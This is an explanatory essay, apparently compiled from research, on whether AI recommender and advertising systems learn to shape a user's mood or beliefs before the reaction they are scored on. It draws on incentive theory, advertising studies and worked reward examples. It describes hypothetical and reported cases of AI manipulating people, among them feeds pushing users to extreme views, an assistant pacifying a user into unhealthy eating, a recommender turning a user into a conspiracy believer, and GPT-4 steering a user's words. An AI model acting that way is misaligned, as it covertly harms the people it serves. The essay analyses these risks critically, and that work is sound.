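# Do AI systems learn to change a person's state before the response they are scored on?

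## What it means to change a person's state before measuring a response

Developers train recommender systems, advertising systems and chatbots on people's reactions to them. They pick a reaction they can count, such as a click, a purchase, a rating or a return visit, and training adjusts the system to get more of it. This reaction is the measured outcome. It depends partly on what the system offers and partly on the user state, which is the person's mood, attention, beliefs and interests at that moment. The same advertisement can fail with someone in the morning and succeed with them in the evening.

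A system that talks to people, or chooses what they read, can affect their state before it asks them for anything. State shaping means choosing what to say or show because the resulting state will raise the measured outcome. Salespeople do this when they warm up a customer before naming a price. The best-known worry about AI systems doing it concerns social media feeds. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on how to recognise goal-directed systems, summarises the worry that a feed might nudge people towards more extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. It is an open question whether training alone leads AI systems to shape people's states without anyone asking them to.

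### One article, one advertisement

Suppose a news app chooses an article each time a reader opens it and places an advertisement underneath, say for a walking holiday. The app scores a point only if she clicks on the advertisement. Choosing the article is an upstream action, meaning anything the system shows or says before the measured outcome that can affect the user's state. The article is also the advertisement's editorial context, the material that surrounds it. Suppose also that readers in a cheerful, restless mood click on travel advertisements more often than tired or worried ones.

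The app can win more clicks without changing her mood. If she has spent the week reading about hiking boots, it can show her an advertisement for boots, which may suit her better than the holiday one. State targeting does not change her mood either, but the app waits to show the holiday advertisement until an evening when she has chosen to open a sunny article about the Dolomites. State shaping begins when the app gives her the Dolomites article instead of the council budget story it would otherwise have chosen, because readers who finish the Dolomites article click more on whatever comes next.

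Targeting and shaping can look identical in a single visit. In both cases, the reader sees the same article and the same advertisement, and clicks. They differ in why the article was there, which a record of that visit doesn't include.

In 2018 The New York Times began to sell advertising slots according to the emotions its articles evoke, the journalism institute Poynter (2019) reported. Volunteer readers had described how sample stories made them feel by choosing from a list of 18 emotions, including "adventurous", "nostalgic" and "in the mood to spend". The newspaper used 150,000 of these data points to build an algorithm that predicts the emotions a new story will evoke. Advertisers can buy slots beside stories that evoke feelings suited to their pitch, and avoid upsetting stories that might make readers less receptive. The executive in charge told Poynter that the scheme has no influence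 on what the newsroom covers.

That is state targeting, as long as it remains true. But an app with an automatic front page also chooses which existing stories each reader sees. If it used advertising clicks to rank those stories, it would be using the same emotion labels for state shaping, even if journalists changed nothing in the stories themselves.

A click rate can also rise because the audience changes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender whose performance is measured by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can do better by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away the unpredictable ones. The average then improves although no individual reader's mood or interests have changed. This is a form of selection, closer to targeting than to shaping, and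 anyone who looks only at averages can mistake it for either.

### Policy, reward and horizon

The app's policy is the rule it uses to pick the next article or advertisement. The app learns this rule through training, which starts from a poor policy and adjusts it over many visits to increase the reward, here one point per click. What the policy can learn to exploit depends heavily on the horizon, which is the number of later steps whose rewards count when training evaluates an action.

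In one possible version of the app, human editors choose the articles and the software chooses only the advertisement. The software estimates how likely this reader is to click each advertisement on this page, and it usually shows the one with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses nearly this set-up to illustrate what specialists call a contextual bandit. The web page is given, the system selects the advertisement, and in the model that selection does not affect the next situation the system faces. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) classes the contextual bandit as a decision problem with a horizon of one, and its causal diagram has no arrow from the action to the next state.

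Full reinforcement learning includes the effect of an action on the person's later state. If the software also chooses the article, and training credits that choice with any click that follows, the policy picks an article partly for its own appeal and partly for the state in which it leaves the reader. A myopic version would judge the article only by the reward received at the step when it is shown.

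An advertisement or a headline can change someone's mood even if the engineers' mathematical model leaves out that effect. Krueger and colleagues make this criticism of content recommendation in general, where developers commonly assume that users stay the same whatever the system shows them.

A horizon of one does not rule out state shaping either. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that people usually read a post before they decide whether to "like" it, so a post that stirs their emotions can earn its reward within a single step. If the news app chose the article and advertisement together, the article would affect the reader before the click, and even a myopic learner would credit the pair. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give clickbait as a case where a short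 horizon is the problem. Clickbait earns reward immediately but later erodes users' trust in the system, a loss the system takes into account only if it has a longer horizon.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between a system having an incentive to do something and actually doing it, which are easy to confuse. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually adopts the behaviour.

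In the news app, whether the incentive to swap in the Dolomites piece is present depends on the readers and the scoring. It is present if the swap gains more clicks than it loses, for instance from readers who wanted the budget story and close the app. The publisher could test this without a learning system by randomly assigning readers one article or the other and counting clicks on the same advertisement.

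Causal reasoning can show, without an experiment, where a system could have an incentive to change a person's state. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) represent a recommender as a causal diagram and prove that an incentive to control something is possible only where a path runs from the system's decision, through that thing, to the reward. When the reward is clicks, the user's opinions lie on such a path. They suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, in which case posts that induce strong emotions could raise the click rate. They acknowledge that the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. A weak incentive may affect the system's choices less than the incentive to match posts well to users.

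Whether an incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose that a publisher wants advertising clicks, but training credits the choice of article only with what happens before the advertisement appears. The incentive to shape the reader's mood is then present but hidden. If an engineer later extends the horizon to include the advertisement, perhaps for an unrelated reason, training may reveal the incentive, although the publisher's goal has not changed. To establish whether an algorithm reveals an incentive, researchers have to run or analyse the algorithm in a setting where they already know that acting on the incentive serves the goal.

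Only a trained system's choices can show whether that system pursues an incentive. A negative result is hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues list several reasons why a learner might fail to pursue an incentive that its training has revealed: too little capacity, too little training, bad luck, or another incentive that dominates. They therefore built test environments so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour. For the reasons they list, an audit that finds no pursuit in one version of the news app is weak evidence about the next version, trained on more data.

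Positive results can mislead as well, because a system may change people as a side effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reports a simulation in which the researchers removed a recommender's incentive to alter its users' preferences. The preferences still drifted, though more slowly, because simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw and an accurate recommender kept showing them the same topics. Real users also change for reasons unrelated to the system, so any change has to be compared with a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a no-action baseline, which is how the person's state would have developed had the system done nothing. A departure from that baseline shows that the system influenced the person, but it counts as state shaping only if that influence was the reason for the system's choice.

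### State shaping is not always manipulation

In 2023, Carroll and co-authors surveyed definitions of manipulation by AI systems and found that they are based on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would serve its objective. It has intent if it acts as if it were pursuing that incentive, which implies nothing about an inner life. Influence is covert when the person does not notice it or does not understand its purpose, and harmful when it leaves them worse off. The definition Carroll and co-authors chose requires incentive, intent and covertness, but not harm.

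State shaping involves the incentive and the as-if intent, but the influence need not be covert or harmful. For example, a teacher shapes her pupils' state when she spends ten minutes on a film about volcanoes before a geography test because interested pupils score better. She hides nothing, the interest is valuable in itself, and the pupils would hardly mind learning why she showed the film. Carroll and colleagues note that in education and therapy, an AI system's main value may be its beneficial influence on the person.

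The news app might prominently display a story about burglaries to a reader who lives alone, because frightened readers click on advertisements for alarms. She assumes the story is prominent because it is important news. She ends the evening more afraid than the facts warrant, and she would object if she knew why the app had shown it to her. Like the teacher, the app changes a person's state before measuring a response, and its conduct is objectionable only because it is covert and harmful.

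Both features are contested. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of ways to expose manipulative language models, still defines manipulation as a system covertly steering beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* reports the objection that requiring covertness is too strict, because many clear cases of manipulation happen in the open. A guilt trip, for example, can work on someone who fully recognises it.

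It can be unclear who should judge whether a change harms a person. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. By the end, Alice eats badly and is content, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

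Harm can also occur without state shaping. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, alleged in written answers to a US Senate subcommittee (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025) that the company identified teenagers in fragile emotional states and sold advertisers access to them. Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) had denied offering any tool to target people by emotional state, and described the research behind the press reports as anonymous, aggregated and never used for targeting. If her account is right, this was state targeting, because the advertisers were buying access to teenagers who were already vulnerable, and most people would find it worse than much state shaping.

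### The question in testable form

Observers can test a claim about a system's reasons by asking whether the system would have chosen the same earlier action if the person's later response had not counted toward its score.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Alice waters her plants, but she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so their growth was her reason. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money, but he would still want it if the car were certain to be wrecked anyway, so the destruction of the car was a side effect.

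For the news app, the experimenter awards the point whether or not the reader clicks, trains the policy again, and checks which article it shows. If the policy shows the budget story again, the click was the reason it had shown the Dolomites piece instead, but if it still shows the Dolomites piece, there is another reason.

That does not show that her mood was the reason. A long, absorbing article may keep readers on the page until the advertisement loads, or her reaction to the article may help the app pick a suitable advertisement. To separate these possibilities, the experimenter has to intervene on the state, for example by using simulated readers who are equally cheerful after either article. *Discovering Agents* uses a similar test, treating a recommender's influence as goal-directed if the recommender adapts its behaviour when the way its content affects people changes.

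Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version of their test on the language model GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints until the user said the word, then stopped. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey" as a step towards getting "banana".

The same experiments show how this kind of test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the danger of the request obvious. Taken literally, though, the test implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user, because it changed course once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. To find out why a system chose an earlier action, an experimenter must therefore make the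 later response worthless to the system without changing anything else that affects the choice. This is easier to do in a reward function than in a conversation.

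## How mood and surrounding content change responses to advertising

Changing a reader's mood helps an advertising system only if her mood affects how she responds to the advertisement. Marketing researchers have studied that link since about 1960, often by placing the same commercials in different television programmes. They did much of this work to help advertisers decide where to buy space, but a system that also chooses the article or programme could use the same effects to shape a person's state before showing the advertisement.

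Kwon (2016), in *Media Engagement in Advertising Research*, reviewed 234 manuscripts from 1960 to 2013 and counted about 133 theories of how media surroundings affect advertising. Researchers in this field had used roughly 70 measures of context and 15 of effectiveness, so two studies of "context effects" may have little in common.

### Mood that outlasts the programme

The simplest theory is that mood carries over. A viewer who was laughing just before the commercial break is still cheerful when the first advertisement appears. Cheerful people recall pleasant things more easily, including pleasant experiences with the product, so they judge it more favorably.

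Goldberg and Gorn (1987), in *Happy and Sad TV Programs*, showed viewers a happy or a sad television programme containing both emotional and informational commercials. Viewers of the happy programme felt happier during both the programme and the commercials. They also rated the commercials as more effective, had more positive thoughts in response and, to some extent, remembered them better. The programme affected viewers' mood more during the emotional commercials than during the informational ones.

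The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed a different explanation, in which people treat their feelings as information. A reader deciding whether a walking holiday appeals to her may notice that she feels good and conclude that she likes the holiday, even though a funny article put her in that mood. This can happen without her recalling past holidays. If this theory is right, the effect should shrink once she realises that the article cheered her up. A system that relied on this effect would work better on readers who did not notice why they felt good, which would make its influence covert.

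*Feeling and Liking Responses to Television Programs* (Murry, Lastovicka and Singh, 1992) found that the feelings a programme aroused had no detectable effect on students' attitudes to the commercials that followed or to the brands. The researchers randomly assigned 203 psychology students to watch a cheerful, sad or neutral programme followed by five commercials, and told them that the study compared stereo with ordinary sound. The cheerful programmes were *Cheers* and *The Cosby Show*, and the sad ones included *Brian's Song*, a film about a dying footballer.

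How much the students liked the programme did matter, though it explained only about 3% of the variation in their attitudes. They liked the sad programmes about as much as the cheerful ones and the neutral programmes much less, so a well-liked sad programme may be as good a place for an advertisement as a cheerful one. The effect of liking appeared only for commercials that viewers found more involving, such as those for fast food and hair gel, and only when they came first in the break. It had gone by the fifth commercial. Since the researchers could not randomly assign liking, some of the effect may come from students who are easy to please.

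A step in the procedure may help explain the disagreement with Goldberg and Gorn. Before rating the commercials, the students read 60 dull statements, such as "Utah is the beehive state", which brought their moods back to a common level. This removed any influence of mood on how they answered the questionnaire and left only the impressions they had formed while watching. That suits a study of those impressions, but an online reader clicks while still in the mood the article created, so an advertising system could benefit from the influence that Murry and colleagues removed.

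Whether mood appears to change responses to advertising also depends on which response is measured. In an experiment described in *The impact of program induced mood on the effectiveness of television advertisements* (1993), viewers in a good mood rated commercials as more effective and said they were more likely to buy the product, but they did not remember more of the message or think better of the product.

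### Effort, priming and attention

Mood may also change how carefully people think about an advertisement. *Context is Key* (1998), a study in the Journal of Advertising, placed test advertisements in television programmes that put viewers in good or bad moods. Viewers in a bad mood processed the advertisements less systematically. Mood affected both how many thoughts viewers had about an advertisement and how those thoughts influenced their attitude towards it.

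Davis (2000) summarises other work on emotion and persuasion that had pointed the opposite way, with happy people relying more on superficial cues and sad people paying more attention to the substance of a message. Even if researchers settled this, the best mood would still depend on the advertisement, because close attention helps one that makes a good case and may hurt one that depends on an attractive presenter.

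In priming, an article brings a concept to mind, and the reader uses it to interpret what comes next. If an advertisement describes a car as large, someone who has just read about road accidents may take this to mean that the car is safe, while someone who has just read about petrol prices may think of what it costs to run. In *The Effects of Contextual Priming in Print Advertisements*, Yi (1990) tested this in two experiments with ambiguous product information. The surrounding material changed which product attributes came to mind most easily, and this affected how people evaluated the brand.

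In later experiments, the effect of context varied with the brand, the delay and the reader. *Contextual priming and applicability* reports that the immediate effect of a context depended on how applicable it was to the advertised brand, but that after a delay, context affected attitudes more generally. Chang, in *The Influence of Ambivalence Toward a Communication Source*, studied advertisements with celebrity endorsers. A relevant story about people similar to the celebrity produced a contrast effect only among participants with mixed feelings about the celebrity. In a contrast effect, a favourable story makes the endorsement less persuasive and an unfavourable one makes it more so. The same page could therefore help an advertisement, hurt it or make no difference, depending on the reader.

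Priming research in general has a poor replication record. In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer reported an experiment in which people unscrambled sentences, some of them about hostile acts, and then read about a man who behaved ambiguously. Those who had seen mostly hostile sentences rated him about three points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who had seen few. When 26 laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2018, the difference was less than a tenth of a point. Yi's experiments are based on the same idea, that a recently activated concept affects how people interpret ambiguous information. Her findings may still be right, because a whole article about a relevant subject is a stronger prompt than a few scrambled sentences, but two experiments from 1990 are weak evidence for a general rule.

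A programme can also make advertisements less memorable by using up viewers' attention. *Context effects on memory for television advertisements* describes an experiment in which 90 people watched either an involving or a relatively uninvolving programme with six unfamiliar advertisements. The more suspenseful, challenging and involving they found the programme, the less they remembered of the advertisements. On this account, a gripping programme is a bad place to advertise because viewers are still thinking about the story during the break.

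### What people remember

Kwon and three colleagues later pooled this research in two meta-analyses. The first, published in 2019, covers memory for advertisements and combines 497 results from 70 studies up to 2013.

Each result is a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Here a positive r means that people remember advertisements better when the surrounding content has more of some feature, and a negative r means that they remember them worse. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in memory that goes along with variation in that feature. The average correlation across all 497 results was .15, and .15 squared is about .02, so context accounts for roughly 2% of the differences in how well people remember advertisements.

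A correlation of .15 is small, though larger than it sounds when described as 2% of the variation. Suppose half of all viewers see an advertisement in a favourable setting, and half of all viewers remember it. The correlation would then mean that about 57 or 58 of every 100 viewers in the favourable setting remember it, compared with 42 or 43 of every 100 in the other setting. The researchers adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for imprecise measurement, so the raw differences in the studies were somewhat smaller.

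The average hides large differences between kinds of content:

| Feature of the surrounding content | r with memory for the advertisement | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer's involvement | .21 | 4% |
| Match between content and advertisement | .19 | 4% |
| Liking for the programme | .17 | 3% |
| Arousal | −.05 | under 1% |
| Humour | −.10 | 1% |
| Suspense | −.13 | 2% |
| Violence | −.25 | 6% |
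| Sexual content | −.45 | 20% |

The figure for sexual content is striking but may be unreliable. The team broke down the figures further only for features with more than 20 results, which excluded sexual content, liking, and the match between content and advertisement. The figure for violence rests on more results and was similar across several measures of memory.

People remembered advertisements better when they liked the programme, but worse when it was humorous or suspenseful, even though people often enjoy humour and suspense. So an editor who wanted readers to remember the advertisements could not just choose the content they would enjoy most. The involvement result also conflicts with the experiment with 90 viewers, in which an absorbing programme reduced memory for its advertisements.

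Several of these relationships disappear or change direction between settings. Enjoyable content went with better memory for advertisements in computer games (r = .29) but worse memory in magazines (r = −.33). Humour went with much worse memory among children (r = −.40) but had no significant relationship with memory among college students. Arousing content went with slightly better memory for advertisements for personal care products, but worse memory for those for cars and electronics. Some of these subgroups are small, so a few of the reversals may be due to chance in which studies fell into each one. But sampling and measurement error could explain only about 6% of the variation among the 497 results, so most of the rest must come from real differences between the contexts, products, people and methods.

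It is unclear how far the findings apply to a modern feed. Of the 70 studies, 71% were laboratory experiments, about half used college students, 69% looked at television, and only four concerned the internet or websites. Many studies contributed several results each, so the 497 results are not independent.

Involvement had a correlation of .21 with memory in studies that observed people without an experiment, but only .09 in experiments. Kwon's team suggests that people become more involved in media they have chosen at home than in whatever a laboratory shows them, which is plausible. But some people may also pay close attention to everything on the page, in which case making an article more involving would do less for the advertisement than the .21 correlation implies. Only an experiment can separate these explanations.

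Remembering an advertisement is also less useful to the advertiser than remembering the brand. Involvement was associated with better memory for the content of advertisements, but had no significant relationship with memory for the brand. A viewer might remember the joke in a sofa advertisement but not which company was selling the sofa.

### Attitudes, and the gap before a purchase

The second meta-analysis, *Putting Things into Context* (Kwon, Nyilasy and colleagues, 2021), looks at what people think of an advertisement, brand or product, and whether they intend to buy. It combined 597 results from 96 studies spanning 31 years, with 139,233 participants. Three aspects of context had stronger effects than others: how involved people felt, how absorbed they were in the content, and how much they trusted the publication or channel.

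Matching an advertisement to the content around it had only a very weak effect on attitudes and intentions, although researchers had studied this more than any other objective feature of context. This weakens the case for the common advice to put boot advertisements beside hiking articles. A match seems to help people remember the advertisement, at least in the earlier meta-analysis, but it does little to make them want the boots. A hiking article may still attract readers who already want boots, but an advertiser who profits from that is using state targeting.

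Losing oneself in a story shows the opposite pattern. It had no significant overall relationship with memory in the 2019 analysis but was one of the stronger influences on attitudes in the 2021 analysis. Kwon's team also cites an experiment in which arousing content made people remember advertisements less well but was associated with more favourable attitudes towards them. A system that learned to raise recall could therefore choose different articles from one that learned to raise liking, even with the same readers and advertisements.

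Neither outcome is a purchase, and people who say they intend to buy may not do so, because they forget, overstated their intention to researchers, or find the product too expensive. A literature review by the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an industry body, concludes that attention to the surrounding content probably transfers to the advertisement. The foundation also says more research is needed on whether advertising in relevant contexts pays for itself.

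### Advertisements beside bad news

Advertisers have acted on the theory that mood carries over from content to ads, sometimes at considerable cost to newspapers. Simonov, Valletti and Veiga (2024) report in *Attention Spillovers from News to Ads* that visits to online media rose by almost half in spring 2020, while digital advertising fell by 25–35%. Economic uncertainty explains part of the fall, but many companies had also set their software to avoid pages about the pandemic.

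The three economists tested whether such pages harm advertisements. They recruited 1,013 people in Britain and the United States and showed each person nine real news articles, eight of which carried advertisements for well-known brands. They randomly assigned the brands to the articles. Some articles were "hard" news about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter protests, and others were softer. Software used the camera on each participant's computer or phone to track where they looked. Afterwards, participants chose between a voucher for each brand, worth £10 or $10, and a smaller amount of cash. They knew they would receive one of their choices, so the decision had real consequences, unlike a stated intention to buy.

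The longer participants looked at an article, the longer they looked at its advertisements. On average they spent about 75 seconds on an article and less than three on its advertisements. Each extra second on an article added roughly 0.008 of a second on the advertisements, and each extra second on an advertisement raised the chance of choosing the brand's voucher by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 35%. By these figures, an article that held a reader for 100 seconds longer would raise her chance of choosing the voucher by about 0.6 percentage points. This contradicts the idea that an absorbing story leaves less attention for advertisements, though a web page shows the story and the advertisements together, unlike a television break.

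Hard news did not detectably harm the advertising beside it. Compared with soft news, participants spent less time on the articles and about half a second less on the advertisements, but each second spent looking at an advertisement seemed to affect their choices at least as much. The difference in effect was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that distressing news helps to sell things. It also covered two subjects in one summer, when readers may already have been tired of both.

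Industry surveys point in the same direction but deserve more suspicion. The Current reported that the marketing group Stagwell, whose chief executive has urged brands to advertise beside news, tested ten real advertisements with nearly 50,000 American adults. According to Marketing Dive, an average of 65% of Generation Z respondents said they would buy a product advertised beside stories about the conflict in the Middle East, compared with 67% beside crime stories and 69% beside sports stories. Lewis (2025), in *Ads next to 'brand unsafe' content deliver stronger results, research finds*, describes research with commercial clients that measured "brand lift", an industry term for how much an advertisement improves people's response to a brand. Brand lift was 40% beside supposedly unsafe content and 18% beside safe content. Such a large gap in favour of unsafe content does not match the results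 of the voucher experiment and would need independent confirmation.

Offensive content affects responses to advertising differently from sad or worrying news. In two experiments reported in *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media* (2021), people who saw a brand's advertisement next to offensive posts blamed the brand, felt worse about it and became more inclined to criticise it to others, even when the placement seemed accidental. In *Brands in Unsafe Places*, Grewal, Vana and Stephen (2025) combine Twitter data with six experiments and argue that such incidents damage trust. The effect works through a belief about the brand, because readers take the neighbouring content as a clue to what the company stands for. Even a reader in an excellent mood could therefore hold the placement against the brand.

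Televised sport provides a natural test of how mood affects responses to advertising, because events in a match please one side's fans and upset the other's while both see the same commercials. Nian, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Examining the Impact of Television-Program-Induced Emotions…*, used the 2016 Super Bowl for such a test. Events in the game changed the tone and emotional intensity of what fans wrote online about the advertisements. Comments were more favourable when the emotion in the advertisement matched the one the game had just produced. This is better evidence of mood's effect on spontaneous reactions than a laboratory questionnaire would give. But people who post about commercials during a match are an unusual group, and a favourable post does not show that the person bought the product.

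Associating a brand with something unpleasant can even make people prefer it. Saint Clair and Cunha (2024), in *When Learning Negative Brand Associations Leads to Positive Evaluations of Effectiveness*, argue that people learn that things that work are often unpleasant, such as bitter medicine and hard study, and then infer that unpleasant things work. In their experiments, participants repeatedly saw one brand of vitamins with pleasant images and another with unpleasant ones. When the researchers got participants to think about effectiveness, more of them preferred the brand with the unpleasant images. When participants thought instead about which product they would like, they showed the usual preference for pleasant associations.

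Saint Clair and Cunha then ran Facebook advertisements for an invented news app called Newsie, pairing pleasant or unpleasant images with one of two slogans, and counted clicks. Terry College of Business' *Making the best of bad vibes*, an account from Cunha's own university, reports that pleasant images raised the click rate when the slogan called the app the most "user friendly", and unpleasant images raised it when the slogan called the app the "most effective". The images represented the app's own content, so the experiment did not test the effect of surrounding material alone. It does show that changing two words in an advertisement can reverse which images get more clicks from real users.

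### What an advertising system could exploit

A system that looked for one mood to sell everything would probably gain little. In the earlier example, cheerful readers of a news app were assumed to click more on travel advertisements, but this research does not establish that they do. The app would have to learn which mood helps sell each product, and the answer might be different for a walking holiday and a burglar alarm. People buy burglar alarms because they work, so the research on vitamins gives some reason to expect a frightening story to help sell them, although those experiments used unpleasant images and did not test fear.

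Researchers struggle to study effects that depend on the product, the slogan and the person, because each combination needs its own experiment. A learning system can test these combinations as part of its ordinary work. It needs only some variation in what it shows and a record of which articles came before which clicks, not a theory of mood. A large platform also has enough visits to detect effects that a laboratory would miss. If unpleasant images raise clicks for one slogan and lower them for another, the average effect could be close to zero, but a system that learned the difference could get more clicks for both.

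Attention is the part of the user state with the best evidence, because the voucher experiment randomly paired articles with advertisements and measured choices with real consequences. Influencing attention is also the least likely to raise suspicion, since publishers have always wanted absorbing articles and most readers want them too. A system that chose articles for the attention they carried over to advertisements might therefore usually make the same choices as a good editor, and differ only when the most absorbing article was a poor use of the reader's time.

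The evidence on mood is weaker, and it covers only the effect of mood on responses, which is half of what state shaping requires. Most of these researchers chose programmes that they already knew would make people happy or sad, then measured the response to an advertisement. An automated system would have to work with whatever articles it had, for readers who can leave the page at any moment. Facebook has separately tested, on its own users, whether a feed can shift people's moods much. If an article changes a reader's mood only a little, and her mood changes her response only a little, the combined effect on clicks will be smaller than either. Changing her mood would then have to compete with the much simpler strategy of showing her an advertisement for something she already wants.

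## When an objective rewards changing the person's state

Exploiting even a small effect on a reader's mood can raise the app's score if the score gives enough weight to what happens afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the news app is choosing which of two articles to place above an advertisement for burglar alarms. The calm article scores 0.10 points for reading value, say for the time the reader spends enjoying it, and leaves her with a 0.02 chance of clicking on the advertisement. The unsettling article scores 0.08 points, but it leaves her worried enough to have a 0.05 chance of clicking. A click is worth one point, but because it comes later, training multiplies that point by a weight between 0 and 1, which researchers usually write as γ (gamma).

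On average, the calm article is then worth 0.10 + 0.02γ and the unsettling one 0.08 + 0.05γ. The unsettling article scores 0.02 points lower on reading value but 0.03γ higher on clicks, so its total is higher once γ exceeds 2/3. The calm article leads by 0.11 to 0.105 when γ is 0.5, but trails by 0.12 to 0.13 when γ is 1 and the click has full weight.

The publisher's choice of what to count can matter more than γ. If only the click counts, the comparison is between 0.02γ for the calm article and 0.05γ for the unsettling one, so the unsettling article scores higher for any positive γ. Reading value was the only part of the score that favoured the calm article.

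Now suppose that unsettled readers also open the app less often afterwards, so the app loses 0.02 points from missed visits. When this loss is counted, the calm article is ahead again, by 0.12 to 0.11. The table gives the totals with everything at full weight.

| What the score counts | Calm article | Unsettling article |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Reading and click | 0.12 | 0.13 |
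| Reading, click and future visits | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Click | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Click and future visits | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If the publisher counts reading, the unsettling article becomes the better choice when the horizon is extended to include the click, but stops being the better choice when future visits are included too. If the publisher does not count reading, the lost visits are worth too little to change the result.

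### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to connect a system's decision to the things it affects and to the score. In the news app's diagram, one arrow goes from the choice of article to reading value, which counts towards the score. Another goes from the choice of article to the reader's mood, and a third from her mood to the click, which also counts. To include lost visits, the publisher would add an arrow from the reader's mood to her future visits and count those too.

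Everitt and colleagues would say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over the reader's mood if influencing her mood is a means of changing the reward. This requires that the action can affect the state and that the state affects the reward. In one diagram in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, a state has no effect on the reward, so the system has no incentive to control it. Likewise, if the news app were rewarded only for reading value, unsettling articles would still worry readers, but the worry would not increase the app's reward.

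The reader's mood when she opens the app affects whether she clicks, but an article she has not yet read cannot change that mood. The app can still gain by detecting the mood and choosing an advertisement to suit it, which is state targeting.

The formal definition uses a hypothetical reader who gets the reading value of one article and the mood produced by another. Let U be the total score under the app's best policy. Let U_d be the score under the same policy if only the reader's mood were changed, to the mood article d would have produced. The app has a control incentive over her mood if, for some article d, U_d and U have different expected values. If several policies tie for best, this must hold for each of them.

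With γ at 0.5, the best policy shows the calm article and scores 0.11. The calm article's reading value combined with the unsettling article's mood would score 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, so the app has a control incentive over her mood even while it shows her the calm article. The same is true for any γ above zero, and 2/3 is only the value above which this particular unsettling article scores higher than the calm one. If an editor added a third article that was equally unsettling but had a reading value of 0.095, the app would score 0.12 by showing it. New articles, like new training data, can therefore make an earlier audit out of date.

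Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive requires a path from the decision through the state to the reward. They also prove that, for any diagram with such a path, some set of numbers that fits the diagram produces the incentive. A diagram alone can therefore rule out a control incentive, but confirming one requires the numbers.

### When the person's judgement changes too

In the news app, worry makes the reader click more often but does not change how much any article or click is worth. A system may also change how much a person values what it shows them. Carroll and colleagues model this with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system observes the state of the world, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A single, fixed reward function scores every action.

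The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which is close to the user state described earlier. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. The same person can therefore score the same action differently before and after θ changes.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, and scores being shown them at −100 and inaction at 10. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores being shown them at 100 and inaction at −100. He stays a believer as long as the system keeps showing them to him, and returns to his original preferences when it stops.

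The objective that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward adds up Bob's score at each step, as he judges it at that step. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to maximising it, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Over one step, inaction scores 10 and conspiracy theories score −100. Over two steps, inaction still leads by 20 to 0, because the first 100 points Bob gives as a believer only cancel the initial loss. Over three steps, conspiracy theories lead by 100 to 30, and their lead grows by 90 with every further step, because Bob's original objection counts only once while his later approval counts at every step after that.

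A critic might say that Bob's objection should count for more than 100 points, because he objects to a long future as a believer rather than to one video. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the original Bob could raise his score to prevent the change, the believer could do the same to secure it, and neither would have a reason to stop. A defender of real-time reward might instead argue that, if the numbers are right, becoming a believer leaves Bob better off in total. That assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. The second assumption seems hard to check, because Bob is never both versions at once.

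A system can also raise a person's approval gradually. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes and each item's qualities as directions. The user's rating of an item depends on the angle between the two, ranging from 1 if they point the same way to −1 if they point opposite ways. After each item, the user's tastes turn towards it if the user liked it and away from it if not.

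Under these rules, a recommender can earn nearly perfect ratings by showing the same item repeatedly, if the user liked it at least slightly at first. Suppose the user first rates an item at 0.2 and the model's step size, which sets how fast tastes shift, is 0.1. The rating reaches 0.47 after 10 showings, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. A recommender that always matched the user's tastes perfectly would score higher at first, but its lead in total ratings would never exceed a fixed limit, however long the two systems ran.

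The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge has the opposite effect, so a real service that repeated itself like this would probably lose users. But if tastes change even partly in the way they describe, high ratings are weak evidence that a recommender has found what its users originally liked.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

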